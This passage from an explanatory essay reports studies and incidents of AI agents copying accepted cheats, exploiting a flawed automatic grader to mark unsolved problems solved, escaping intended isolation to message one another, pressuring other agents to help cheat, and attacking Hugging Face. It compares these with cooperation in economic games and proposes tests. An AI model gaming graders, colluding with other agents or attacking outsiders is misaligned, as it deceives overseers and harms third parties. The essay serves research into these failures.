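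Vaid then kept the cheat the same and changed what the record said about it. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Acceptance therefore mattered, as the agents had written, but it was not the only cause, because most agents still copied the cheat. They also got a working method from the record, but seldom gave this as their main reason.

### From games to real tasks

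Vaid's experiments are closer to real work than a payoff table is, and they show how much an agent's conduct can depend on the agents around it. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, it cheated 94% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted and 4% of the time after seeing only honest work. If each of 16 agents had an independent 7% chance of cheating, at least one would cheat in about 69% of teams, and the others might then follow. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* similarly says that when one copy of a model goes wrong in a given context, other copies are likely to do the same.

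The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes agents using a cheat that nobody had planted. Google DeepMind had 100 agents working on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had correctly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and the group used it to get the other 34 problems marked as solved within 27 minutes.

Seeing an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments seems to have influenced agents only briefly. When agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. The scripted cooperators in the public goods game likewise had little effect once agents moved to a new group with only a short summary.

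Vaid and Affonso both tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, but two shared models are too few to establish whether play in games predicts conduct elsewhere. GPT-4.1 followed its partners in both settings. In one, it cooperated 72% of the time after its partner cooperated and 1.5% of the time after its partner defected. In the other, its cheating rose from 9% to 86% after it saw one accepted cheat. The similarity may be a coincidence, and copying a cheat isn't defection in a social dilemma, since no teammate loses by it.

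Rankings of models may not carry over from one coding study to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, while most OpenAI models often copied the cheat. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The model versions and tasks differed, but if a ranking can reverse between two coding studies, play in a matrix game is unlikely to predict it reliably.

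An incident in July 2026 comes closer to the kind of cooperation that games measure, in which a player gives something up to help others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined it for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had given agents separate security tasks and meant to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that could help the others cheat. In game terms, they cooperated within the group at the expense of people outside it.

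It is less clear how much these agents gave up. Many had impossible tasks. Other agents acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and sometimes putting heavy pressure on them. One recruiter told an agent that its score was already lost. An agent that expects to fail anyway gives up little by helping, just as a player in the collective-risk game risks little by giving money it expects to lose.

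Some cases are harder to explain this way. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, an online post, notes that some agents helped after completing their own tasks legitimately. It suggests that OpenAI trained agents on a shared group reward, which taught them to accept individual losses. A comment on the post proposes instead that the agents learned to follow instructions found in their surroundings. It cites evidence for both views, including an agent that still had a chance of a good score, weighed the group's benefit against its own risk, and withdrew from an experiment.

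Nobody outside OpenAI can readily check whether games would have predicted any of this. The main model was internal and the investigators could not query it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. But researchers could test the two explanations on other models in a public goods game with messages. If shared rewards are the cause, agents should give up more when the group gains more, even if the messages stay the same. If the agents are following instructions, stronger pressure from other players should have the larger effect, even if the group's gain stays the same.
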